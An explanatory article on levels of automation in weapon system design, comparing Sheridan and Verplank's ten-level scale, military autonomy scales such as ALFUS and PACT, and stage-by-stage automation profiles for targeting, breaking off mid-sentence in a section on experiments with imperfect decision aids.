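# Levels of automation and adaptive automation in weapon system design

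## Dividing the work of an engagement between operator and machine

A level of automation is a step on a scale that runs from a person doing the whole task to a machine doing all of it. Engineers drew up an influential scale in the 1970s for undersea vehicles, and weapon designers later applied the idea to armed drones, missile defences and other systems in which a computer helps find and strike a target. In some designs the level changes during use. Engineers call the automation adaptive if the system itself changes the level, for instance because its operator has too much to do, and adaptable if only the operator can change it.

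### The steps of an engagement

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is searching a valley for a truck that carries ballistic missiles. Its radar detects a truck-sized object under trees. A person or software then has to identify the object, which could be a launcher or a fuel tanker. When the truck drives off, the aircraft has to track it. If there are two launchers and the aircraft has only one missile left, one target has to be selected. The remaining steps are to approve the attack, carry out the strike, and inspect the wreckage to assess whether the target needs a second shot.

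Military writers call this series an engagement sequence, or kill chain. The usual American list, given in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, is slightly different and has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries* explains that to "fix" a target means to work out its exact coordinates. The list has no separate steps for identification and approval, but they deserve their own names because they are where mistakes about whom to attack are made or caught. Under Air Force doctrine, identification involves determining whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of platform it is, then, where possible, what it intends to do. Software that is very good at recognising a type of vehicle may be no help in determining intent.

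A real engagement can take only about an hour from sighting to strike. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes one from April 2003 in which Saddam Hussein was reported in a Baghdad neighbourhood at about 2 p.m., a B-1 bomber was on its way at 2:48, and there was a large crater by 3:00. Hussein survived. The strike hit the intended location, so the failure came earlier, either because the sighting was mistaken or because he had already left.

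Engineers automated the steps of an engagement piecemeal. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, traces this history in the United States. The Mk-24 "Fido" torpedo, which first saw combat in May 1943, automated the last stretch of the strike. After an aircraft dropped it, the torpedo detected a U-boat's noise and steered toward it. SAGE, the continental air defence network of the late 1950s, automated tracking. It combined radar reports into tracks and showed its operators which defences were within range, and the operators gave the order to attack. The CBU-105 bomb, which American forces used in Iraq in 2003, automated part of selection. A person selects a group of vehicles, the bomb releases 40 small warheads over the group, and each warhead selects its own vehicle. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine of 1979, could go from detection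 to attack without human involvement. Researchers still examine the steps separately. For example, *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain*, a study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, considers the uses of artificial intelligence function by function.

### Automation, autonomy and permission

Automation means that a machine does something a person would otherwise do. Autonomy is narrower and concerns how much the machine decides without a person after it is switched on. A sophisticated machine need not be autonomous. SAGE did an enormous amount of calculation but left the order to attack to people, whereas CAPTOR selected its own target using fairly simple rules (ignore surface ships, listen for one type of acoustic signature).

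Work distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. A person using a semi-autonomous weapon chooses a target or a specific group of targets before activating it, while an autonomous weapon selects the target itself after a person activates it. Governments have several competing definitions, though many start from a similar distinction.

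A weapon may be capable of more automation than the military allows. The US Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, both air and missile defence systems, have automatic modes for raids too large for human operators to handle. These modes are always available in the software, but someone must decide to switch them on, and a crew with friendly aircraft overhead has good reason not to. LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon, could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack whatever matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but according to Work, the Pentagon's leaders kept the whole weapon out of service because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high.

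Engagement authority is the permission to commit a weapon against a target. In American air operations it passes down a chain. The joint force commander approves the planned missions, the air component commander hands authority to the operators who carry them out, and the operators hold it subject to the rules of engagement and other standing orders. A person can give this permission one shot at a time or long in advance. For example, nobody would have approved an individual attack by a CAPTOR mine, but somebody had to approve laying it, in deep water with no civilian traffic below the surface, where friendly submarines knew to keep away. When a weapon chooses its own target, a person still gives approval, but does so earlier and for a class of targets in a place and period rather than for one target in view.

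Three stock phrases describe the operator's position. An operator *in the loop* must approve each engagement. An operator *on the loop* supervises a weapon that can act alone, and can stop it, as with Patriot and Aegis in their automatic modes. An operator *out of the loop* has no part in the engagement after activation. These phrases are useful but somewhat imprecise. "Out of the loop" describes both a pilot who fires a heat-seeking missile at a particular aircraft and a ship's crew whose mine releases a torpedo a month after they laid it. Neither can recall the weapon, but only the pilot chose the specific target.

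### Fitts's list and the operator as supervisor

The question of how to divide work between people and machines is older than this vocabulary and came from civil aviation. The US Air Navigation Development Board paid ten psychologists to plan research on air traffic control. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), lists what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. This became known as the Fitts list.

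| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
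| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Read literally, the list is a rule for giving each function to whichever side does it better, and critics have attacked that rule for decades. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends the list as a rough theory of what people end up automating, but it also collects the objections, including one from Fitts himself, who in 1962 called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". One objection is that the list goes out of date. Fitts's group was careful to write of present-day machines, and machines have since become good at recognising patterns and at inferring general rules from examples, both of which the list credited to humans. A deeper objection is that giving a function to a machine changes the work that remains, so designers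 cannot simply swap one performer for the other. Judgment is the most important entry for weapons, and also the vaguest.

The pages around the list have aged better than the list. Fitts and colleagues doubted that people could watch an automatic system through long quiet periods and then take over when it broke down, so they proposed that machines check people instead. The foreword to their report warned that not everyone would accept this and called for experiments. They also saw that controllers cannot take over intelligently unless they understand the traffic picture at that moment and shortly before it. Engineers now call this knowledge situation awareness, which covers what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next.

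A related concept is workload, the demand that tasks place on an operator's limited attention and time. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, while dealing with gunboats and possible hostile aircraft at once, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Work blames cognitive overload and argues that better automatic processing of the data might have prevented the disaster. Work may be right, but the *Vincennes* already had the automated Aegis combat system, so a shortage of automation can hardly be the full explanation.

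By the 1970s computers could run whole processes, and the operator's job had become closer to management. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to work out what that job involves. In supervisory control, as the job is called, a person sets goals for a machine, watches it, and intervenes when needed. The machine runs its own control loop, meaning that it senses the result of its action and corrects it without waiting for anyone, as an autopilot does when it holds an altitude. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined remotely operated undersea vehicles, and its ten levels of automation became the model for many later scales.

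Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare the operator to a manager whose staff turn general directions into detailed actions and report back in summary. The operator works in a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from what happened to plan better. For an air defence crew, planning and instructing would include deciding, well before any missile appeared, which kinds of track the system should treat as hostile.

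An operator who sees a process only through a computer depends on that computer, much as a manager who sees only summaries depends on the staff. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. They cite work from 1982 in which fairly inexperienced operators sometimes handed a task to a computer despite readily available evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves. This is close to what researchers now call automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking. Operators who trust a system too little, on the other hand, spend their time checking functions that work.

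### What automation leaves to the operator

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described what can go wrong when people supervise machines. The paper is about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck, and does not discuss weapons. Bainbridge argued that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

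Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without use. A former expert may be a beginner again by the time the machine fails, when something unusual is probably happening and the work demands more skill than normal. Taking over also requires a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions plant operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act at once has to act on very little information.

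Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. If the computer is there because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and Bainbridge asks on what basis, given that the designers put the computer in because human judgment was not good enough. Bainbridge also cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

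Bainbridge suggested remedies for some of these problems. Operators could take manual control for a short period in every shift or, failing that, practise on simulators. She noted that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she recommended a reliable automatic response, and said that the plant should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

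Extending this from process plants to weapons is a small inference. A missile defence crew may spend many quiet hours beside a system that has an automatic mode because raids can come too fast for people to handle. The crew can stop the system, so they are formally "on the loop". Whether they could use a veto well in the few seconds available depends on how alert they are, how much practice they have had and what the display shows them, and the term does not cover any of these factors.

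Weapon designers and regulators face two questions. The first is how designers have described the division of work between operator and machine, and varied it as conditions change. The second is whether those descriptions show where human judgment lies. There are reasons to doubt the descriptions. A task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" for the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) and found them of little help to designers, partly because the right division can differ from one phase of a mission to the next. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) makes a related criticism of the loop, arguing that a person's position relative to a decision does not settle how, or how far, people keep control over a process.

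## The ten-level scale and the military scales built on it

When Sheridan and Verplank drew up their ten levels, nobody knew how to build a robot that could do varied underwater jobs unaided. The two engineers therefore proposed adding modest amounts of computer help while people continued to do the planning and make the higher-level decisions. The levels described how much help a designer could choose to add.

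An experimental arm in their laboratory shows the sort of job they had in mind. An operator could teach it to unscrew a nut. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled outward. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go and repeated the steps. Otherwise the nut was free and the routine ended. The operator could start the routine with one button and take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick. The computer decided on every turn whether the nut was off, but the operator had defined the job down to the force threshold.

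### The ten levels in two versions

The original table took up three pages, with columns for what the person did and what the computer did, and arrows between them. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Few later readers saw any of this. Most knew the scale from a ten-line version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, where Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed applying it separately to four stages of a decision.

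| Level | 1978 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides, then hands the action to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | The computer works out the options | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and recommends one, which the person may disregard | The computer cuts the options down to a few |
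| 4 | The computer picks an action, and the person may or may not carry it out | The computer recommends one option |
| 5 | The computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer picks an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
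| 7 | The computer does the whole job and must report what it did | The computer acts, then must report |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if asked | The computer reports only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports if it decides the person should know | The computer reports only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person |

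For weapons, the change at level 6 is the most important. "Plenty of time" requires the designer to provide enough warning, but a limited time to veto sets no minimum, so five seconds would satisfy it.

Level 1 also changed. In the 1978 wording, the computer could still carry out what the person had decided, roughly as a guided missile flies to a target a pilot has picked. In the later wording, the person does everything, so this very common arrangement has no obvious place on the scale.

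Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". The table was written for single steps by a robot arm, but other people later applied it to whole aircraft.

### Several variables in one number

What changes from one level to the next varies along the scale. From level 1 to level 4, the computer gradually takes over finding options, narrowing them and choosing one. At level 5 it also carries out the action if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action, and at level 7 the person can no longer veto it. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards. At level 10, in the 1978 version, the computer also decides whether to begin.

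The level number combines at least five variables: who generates the options, who chooses, who acts, whether the person can block the action, and what the person is told. Johnson and colleagues trace these to a list in the 1978 report, which separated requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it. Some of these elements are parts of the task, while others, like approving and telling, are communication between two parties.

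The steps are therefore very unequal. Moving a weapon from level 5 to level 6 changes whether it fires when nobody responds, while moving it from level 8 to level 9 changes who decides whether it sends a report. Averaging levels, or calling one weapon "two levels more automated" than another, therefore has no clear meaning.

Many workable designs also fall between the levels. A weapon might wait for approval, fire, and then report the result only if asked. It matches level 5 in its approval rule and level 8 in its reporting. A footnote in the 1978 table allowed for such variations, but the condensed list dropped it.

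Software can also have a lot of influence at a low level of the scale. Suppose it detects eleven vehicles, discards eight as unimportant and shows the remaining three to an officer, who picks one. This is level 3 in the 2000 version. If the officer has no other view of the area, the software alone has ruled out the other eight, and one of them may have been the vehicle that mattered. Johnson and colleagues point out that, in general, filtering the options may give more power than choosing among them, which makes it doubtful that the levels are in order at all.

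### One strike at levels 4 to 7

The distinctions between levels matter most for weapons in the middle of the scale. Suppose the uncrewed aircraft is searching a valley for a missile truck, and its software has classified a vehicle under the trees as a launcher and chosen it as the target. The sensors, software and missile can be identical at all four levels below.

At level 4, the display marks the truck and recommends an attack, but the operator has to aim and fire using the ordinary controls. At level 5, which engineers call management by consent, the computer has already prepared the attack and waits for approval, so a single press launches the missile.

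Level 6 is management by exception. The computer announces that it will attack in, for example, 20 seconds, and does so unless the operator stops it. At level 7, the computer attacks and tells the operator afterward. This report may help the operator assess the damage or hold back a second aircraft, but it comes too late to affect the attack itself.

| Level | What the operator receives | What the operator must do for the strike to happen | If the operator does nothing |
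|---|---|---|---|
| 4: advice | A recommended target | Carry out the attack | No strike |
| 5: consent | A prepared attack | Approve it | No strike |
| 6: timed veto | A warning with a deadline | Nothing | Strike |
| 7: notice afterwards | A report | Nothing | Strike |

If the operator stays silent, a level 5 system leaves the truck alone and a level 6 system destroys it. The operator may be silent because they agree, but also because they are distracted, their screen has frozen or they are dealing with a second emergency. At level 6, the record of the engagement may look the same in any of these cases as if the operator had considered the target and agreed.

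A veto also needs a working way to stop the weapon. Johnson and colleagues note that the original level 6 implies a stop command that the table does not include. In a laboratory the omission hardly matters, because the operator can grab the stick. With a missile, the designer has to specify whether the veto expires at launch or at the last moment when the missile can still turn away, which could easily be 30 seconds later.

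The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" fit this part of the scale fairly well. The operator is in the loop at levels 4 and 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop for that shot at level 7. The terms fit less well when the operator can switch off a whole system but gets no warning before each shot. A crew supervising an air defence system in automatic mode may be "on the loop" for the battle as a whole but at level 7 for each missile.

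### Scales that rank what the machine can do

Johnson and colleagues separate two everyday senses of autonomy. A machine is self-sufficient to the extent that it can do its job without help, and self-directed to the extent that it is free from outside control. A very capable drone that waits for permission before every move would be self-sufficient but hardly self-directed. Military scales differ mainly in which of these two qualities they measure.

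The US Air Force's Autonomous Control Levels rank uncrewed aircraft by ability. Bruce Clough of the Air Force Research Laboratory published them in 2002, when the laboratory needed to measure progress in its research on these aircraft. According to *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020), a review of underwater and aerial vehicles, each level adds abilities to the one below. A radio-controlled drone is at level 0. At level 1 the aircraft flies a mission that people planned in advance, and at level 2 it can switch between stored plans as the situation changes. The next few levels let it handle faults and unexpected events, and the upper levels add coordination and cooperation among several aircraft.

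Accounts differ on where Clough's chart ends. The review puts full autonomy at level 9, while common reproductions of the chart go up to 10. Pentagon roadmaps of the same decade had their own ten-step version, which ended in fully autonomous swarms. "Level 6" on its own is therefore ambiguous, even among people who think they are using the same scale.

Clough's chart also described each level under four headings: what the aircraft perceives, how it analyses and coordinates, how it decides, and what it can do. An aircraft could easily perceive at one level and decide at another. The chart was a sensible yardstick for research because it showed engineers which abilities to develop next, but it was little use for showing who may fire. A group of drones that plans its own routes and divides targets among its members would rank high even if a person had to approve every shot.

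A NASA group planning high-altitude science aircraft found the Air Force levels too numerous and too finely distinguished for its purposes. The group instead adopted six levels, which Young, Yetter and Guynn describe in *System Analysis Applied to Autonomy*, and tied them to "hands-on time", the share of a pilot's attention that an aircraft needs for safe operation.

| NASA level | Nominal share of the pilot's time |
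|---|---|
| 0: remote controlled | 100% |
| 1: simple automation | 80% |
| 2: remotely operated | 50% |
| 3: highly automated | 20% |
| 4: fully autonomous | Less than 5% |
| 5: collaborative operations | At most 100% for all the aircraft together |

Engineers can measure a percentage and use it to plan staffing. One pilot could nominally look after two aircraft at level 2, or five at level 3, provided they did not all need attention at once. Level 5, however, describes a group of aircraft. Each need only be at level 3, so aircraft in a level 5 fleet can be individually less autonomous than one at level 4.

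The group designed the scale for peaceful uses, and applying it to armed aircraft would create another problem because hands-on time counts only the pilot, not whoever operates the sensors or payload. An armed drone could be at level 4 because it hardly needs a pilot, even if a weapons operator worked constantly to choose every target.

### Adding the difficulty of the mission

By 2003 several American agencies had their own level scales, including one from the Army Science Board. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, brought the agencies together in a working group to agree on common definitions. NIST said that agencies were starting to specify what uncrewed systems should be able to do, and needed standard terms to write specifications and measure performance. Bruemmer, Ferlis and colleagues, who wrote the group's volume on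 terminology, came from the Army, Navy, Air Force, NIST and the Departments of Energy and Transportation. Clough was among the contributors.

The working group based its framework on a fair criticism of simpler scales, that operating without people is no great achievement if the job is trivial. A vehicle that drives itself down an empty test track deserves less credit than one that drives itself through a damaged city. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007) therefore assesses a system on three axes: the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment, and the system's independence from people. An evaluator breaks the mission into smaller tasks, scores them on measures for each axis, and combines the scores. A simpler summary version runs from 0 to 10.

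The three axes carry more information than any single level, and combining them loses some of it. A vehicle that handles difficult terrain with frequent help may get the same total as one that handles an easy road alone, though the difference would matter to both a commander and a lawyer.

Mission complexity is also a poor guide to what is at stake in an attack. Flying to a fixed building at known coordinates may be simple, while deciding whether civilians are inside may be very hard. If the designer leaves that decision out of the machine's mission, the machine's score does not reflect the difficulty.

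ALFUS did not become the single government-wide standard that its sponsors wanted. Its developers moved toward measuring performance for a particular mission, environment and system, which Huang, Messina and colleagues (2010) describe as a context-based approach. This approach keeps the best idea in ALFUS but gives less weight to the scale of autonomy levels.

*Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022), a briefing from the Mitchell Institute, an American airpower think tank, noted that ALFUS does not specifically address uncrewed aircraft and that the Pentagon's existing categories for such aircraft do not address autonomy. It proposed a framework for the Air Force that separates the behaviour people can observe, the automation that produces it, and the underlying technology. The framework also treats the functions that keep an aircraft flying separately from those that serve its mission.

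The Mitchell Institute also ties autonomy to adaptive behaviour, which it says implies some machine learning. The CAPTOR mine followed fixed rules, so it would not be autonomous under that definition, though it plainly is under Work's, which depends on who selects the target.

### Scales that rank the person's part

The Pentagon's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011–2036*, a planning document published in 2011, used only four levels, and it named each of them after the person's role:

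1. *Human operated*: a person makes all the decisions, though the system may pass on information from its sensors.
2. *Human delegated*: the vehicle performs functions such as automatic flight control when a person switches them on, and stops when the person switches them off.
3. *Human supervised*: the system can carry out a wide range of activities under broad permission from a person. Either of them can start an action, but the system has to stay within its assigned tasks.
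4. *Fully autonomous*: the system turns goals from a person into tasks and performs them without further interaction. A person can still step in during an emergency or change the goals, perhaps after a long delay.

These levels were meant to give planners across the services a short common vocabulary for future robots on land, at sea and in the air. They were reasonable for that purpose, and their names are easier to remember than ten numbers. But they are too broad to describe a strike. A drone that attacks after a 20-second warning and one that attacks and then reports could both be "human supervised", if attacking trucks in the valley is within their assigned tasks. Even at the "fully autonomous" level, a person can still intervene, unlike at level 10 in the 2000 version of the older scale, where the computer acts on its own, ignoring any human.

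The roadmap evidently did not rely on the levels to settle who may kill, because it stated separately that people would keep the decisions to use force and to choose individual targets for the foreseeable future. A system could thus be at level 3 or 4 for flying and searching and still need a person's approval to fire. The levels were official guidance only briefly, because in 2012 the Defense Science Board's task force advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy.

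British researchers had already built a more precise scheme for a narrower job, called Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT). It came from work around 2000 at the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency on a computer assistant for pilots of single-seat fast jets. These pilots have to fly, navigate, watch for threats and manage weapons, often all at once. Ten levels were too many to keep in mind in a cockpit, so PACT has six, each an agreement between pilot and computer about one task.

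| PACT level | What the computer does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: commanded | Nothing | Has full control |
| 1: at call | Gives advice if asked | Asks, then decides and acts |
| 2: advisory | Offers advice | Accepts or ignores it |
| 3: in support | Offers advice, and acts if authorised | Authorises the action |
| 4: direct support | Acts unless the pilot revokes the action | Revokes it if necessary |
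| 5: automatic | Acts on its own | Can interrupt |

PACT ranks levels by the person's authority, and more consistently than the other scales here. Levels 3 and 4 correspond closely to consent and timed veto. The pilot can also set different levels for different tasks, such as leaving defence against incoming missiles on automatic while requiring approval for weapon release, so the aircraft doesn't need a single overall level. After the cockpit project ended, the defence company QinetiQ used PACT in trials in which the crew of a fast jet directed a group of surrogate and simulated uncrewed aircraft.

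PACT barely covers how the computer reports what it has done, although three levels of the 1978 scale are devoted to this. It also doesn't measure how hard a task is or how well the computer performs it, so a good missile-warning system and a poor one can both be at level 5.

### Why the numbers do not convert

The same number means very different things on these scales:

| Scale | What it ranks | Roughly what "level 4" means |
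|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank's | Mainly the division of one decision | The computer recommends, and the person acts |
| Autonomous Control Levels | The machine's ability | One aircraft copes with faults and unexpected events |
| NASA's science aircraft | The pilot's time, then group operation | The aircraft carries out a goal using under 5% of a pilot's time |
| ALFUS summary scale | Mission, environment and independence combined | A lowish combined score |
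| 2011 roadmap | The person's involvement | Fully autonomous, the highest level |
| PACT | The person's authority over one task | The computer acts unless the pilot revokes the action |

The scales measure different things, so a table cannot convert levels on one into levels on another. Israel's Harpy is a drone that flies to a set area, searches for enemy radars and dives on one that it detects. It would rank low on the Air Force chart because it does not need to plan with other aircraft or rethink its mission. For the decision to attack a particular radar, though, it ranks at level 7 or above on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because nobody approves that attack. A team of drones that replans its routes together and requests a person's approval before each shot would rank far above Harpy on the Air Force chart, but below it on Sheridan and Verplank's scale for the decision to attack.

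The two scales rank the two weapons in opposite orders, so no conversion between the scales can preserve the ranking. To rate a weapon on the second scale, an engineer would have to look again at what the machine can do, which step is being rated, and who has to act before the weapon fires.

PACT and the older ten-level scale match most closely, since both describe authority over a single task, but only some of their levels correspond. PACT's "automatic" level could correspond to level 7, 8 or 9, depending on what the computer reports, and the pilot's power to interrupt does not fit any of the three exactly.

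### Scales in current use

Manufacturers still use numbered levels, often from 0 to 5, similar to the car industry's levels of driving automation. BAE Systems' *What are autonomous control systems?* puts most autonomous control systems in use at levels 3 and 4. By the company's definition, a vehicle at those levels can perform all its critical operating functions but needs a person to monitor it and step in if necessary. Level 5, which would work across different kinds of vehicle, is still a research goal. The car industry's level 4 is more demanding because, within its permitted conditions, the car must cope without a person ready to take over.

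Aviation shows little sign of converging on a single scale. Newman (2020), in *Coming to Terms*, an article for the vertical-flight industry, noted that several rival scales, including ALFUS, were in circulation and called the phrase "levels of autonomy" unsound.

A manufacturer's general level of automation for an armed drone does not specify whether the drone can choose a target, which is the main thing a buyer or regulator needs to know. "All critical operating functions" may mean only taking off, navigating and avoiding collisions, or it may also include choosing a target.

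The war in Ukraine has made the omission more serious. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot during the last stretch of flight, so Ukrainian makers have added terminal guidance. The pilot marks a target on the video screen, and software steers the drone to it even if the link fails. Under the 1978 wording, the choice of target is level 1, because the pilot makes the decision and the software carries it out. But the flying after that is fully automatic, and the pilot may be unable to call off the attack once the video is lost.

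A small software change would move the same drone far up the scale, even with the same airframe, camera and warhead. If the program highlights likely vehicles and the pilot picks one, the program does part of the search for options. If the program is allowed to choose another vehicle after losing the first while the link is down, nobody approves the new target. A maker that rates the whole drone might still advertise the same level after such a change.

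Jamming also undermines the levels that depend on communication. A timed veto works only if the warning reaches the operator and the order to stop gets back. Under level 6 rules, a drone that receives no veto goes ahead, so an enemy who jams the link removes the veto and in practice raises the weapon to level 7 or higher. A jammed drone also cannot send the report that level 7 requires. Designers can keep the drone from attacking without a veto by making it break off whenever it loses contact, but then an enemy can stop attacks with a jammer. None of these scales has a level for what the drone does when it loses contact, although that determines whether a person can still prevent the strike.

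## Levels assigned separately to each stage of a decision

One way to fix the ten-level scale is to apply it separately to each of the four stages of a decision, as Parasuraman and colleagues proposed. A machine can then do nearly all of one stage and almost none of the next. The three researchers wanted to give designers an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far.

The search for the missile truck in the valley divides up like this:

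| Stage | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | The operator points the radar and watches everything it returns | Software steers the radar and shows only the returns that pass a filter |
| Information analysis | The operator compares the image with photographs of known launchers | Software combines radar and video and labels the object a launcher |
| Decision selection | The operator thinks of the options and picks one | Software picks the target and the weapon |
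| Action implementation | The operator releases the weapon and guides it by hand | Software releases the weapon and steers it |

Most steps of an engagement fit into one of these stages. Acquisition covers detection, analysis covers identification and tracking, and action covers the strike. Assessing the damage starts the cycle again with new data. Decision selection covers both selecting a target and approving the attack, which is awkward for weapons because it puts a proposal and the permission to act on it in the same stage.

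The ten levels describe decisions, so they fit the other stages only loosely. For example, it is hard to say what a radar would do at level 8, where the computer reports only if asked. Ratings for acquisition and analysis cannot be much more precise than "low", "moderate" or "high".

The four ratings together form a stage profile. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) give a profile for THAAD, the US Army's system for intercepting ballistic missiles. They rate its automation fairly high on acquisition, analysis and decision selection, but low on action implementation because a person controls whether the chosen action goes ahead.

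### Two weapons with the same level

Suppose a pilot finds a truck, decides that it is a launcher and fires a homing missile at it. An officer, meanwhile, uses a targeting aid, software that searches drone video, nominates trucks as targets and sends a fire order to an artillery crew once the officer approves. Both people are "in the loop". On the ten-level scale in its 2000 wording, both systems come closest to level 5, since each acts after a person approves, but their profiles of levels across the stages of the decision are very different.

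| Stage | Homing missile | Targeting aid |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Low: the pilot searches, and the missile's seeker looks where the pilot points it | High: software goes through all the video and discards most of it |
| Analysis | Low: the pilot identifies the truck | High: software labels the truck a launcher |
| Decision | Low: the pilot chooses the target | Moderate: software nominates, and the officer approves or refuses |
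| Action | High: the missile steers itself | Low: a crew aims and fires the gun |

The missile is most likely to go wrong after the pilot's decision, for example if its seeker drifts from the truck to a bus beside it. Engineers would test the seeker on cluttered roads and consider a way to abort the attack in flight. With the targeting aid, the serious mistake probably comes before the officer's decision, when the software mislabels a fuel tanker as a launcher. A better abort command would do little about that, because the officer believes the target is correct. The officer needs the original video and enough time to look at it.

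One weapon is clearly more automated than another only if its level is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. The missile has a higher level for action and the aid has a higher level at every other stage, so neither is more automated overall. Ranking them would require a way to weigh the stages against each other, which nobody has established.

One real counterpart to the targeting aid is the Maven Smart System, which American forces use to identify targets by applying computer vision and machine learning to data from many sources (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Before 2026, about twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. US Central Command reportedly used it extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, getting information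 to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Most of that saving comes from automating the first two stages. Twenty people cannot look at everything that two thousand once did, though a person may still approve every strike.

### The design procedure

In the model's procedure for choosing a profile, the designer decides which stages to automate and proposes a level for each. The designer then applies the primary criteria, which concern the effect on the operator: workload, situation awareness, complacency (a failure to check a machine that usually works) and loss of skill. This gives a provisional profile, which the designer evaluates against the secondary criteria, chiefly how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. If the designer finds a problem under either set of criteria, they change a level and repeat the evaluation.

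A designer could apply the procedure to a hypothetical aircraft that hunts for missile trucks in a valley. The valley is too large for one operator to watch, so the designer begins with high automation of acquisition and analysis, with software scanning the valley and labeling vehicles. The designer also proposes that the software recommend a target and that the missile steer itself.

Judged by the primary criteria, this design has two problems. First, if the display shows only a red symbol marked "launcher", the operator knows what the software concluded but very little about the valley, so the designer keeps the label and adds the image it was based on. The second and more serious problem is the recommendation. After forty correct recommendations, the operator may stop examining the images and may be out of practice when the forty-first is wrong. The designer therefore lowers the level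 of automation at the decision stage, so that the software shows the candidates unranked, with its evidence, and the operator chooses. Steering stays automatic because a person with a delayed video link would do it worse.

The designer turns to the secondary criteria when tests show that the labels are right 95% of the time on open roads but 70% under trees. A mistake could kill the driver of a fuel tanker, so the designer requires a second look from another angle before the software may label anything under trees. The second look takes perhaps two minutes, and the truck may drive away in that time. It also gives the operator another aircraft movement to follow, so the designer has to return to the primary criteria and check workload again.

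The procedure organises these trade-offs but does not specify how much situation awareness is worth two minutes, or how many escaped launchers are worth one tanker driver. Its main benefit is that the designer has to argue about each stage separately, so a good case for automatic steering does not count as a case for automatic target selection.

For armed systems, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend high automation of acquisition and analysis if necessary, but only moderate automation of lethal decisions. The operator should take part in the steps that lead to the decision and also make the final choice. THAAD seems to depart from this advice, because its decision stage is highly automated and the operator has control mainly at the end. Ballistic missiles leave little time for the operator to do more, which may justify the exception.

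### Experiments with imperfect advice

The advice to treat decisions differently is based largely on experiments in which a computer aid was sometimes wrong. Crocoll and Coury (1990) gave people a simulated air-defence task in which they had to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. Some participants received status information about the target, while others received a recommendation about its identity. When the aid was wrong, it hurt the performance of those who received a recommendation more. People with status information still had to reach their own conclusion, which apparently gave them some protection.

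Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) ran a larger test with a more realistic task. Participants looked at a map of enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. They had to pick out the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it. The experiment compared four aids:

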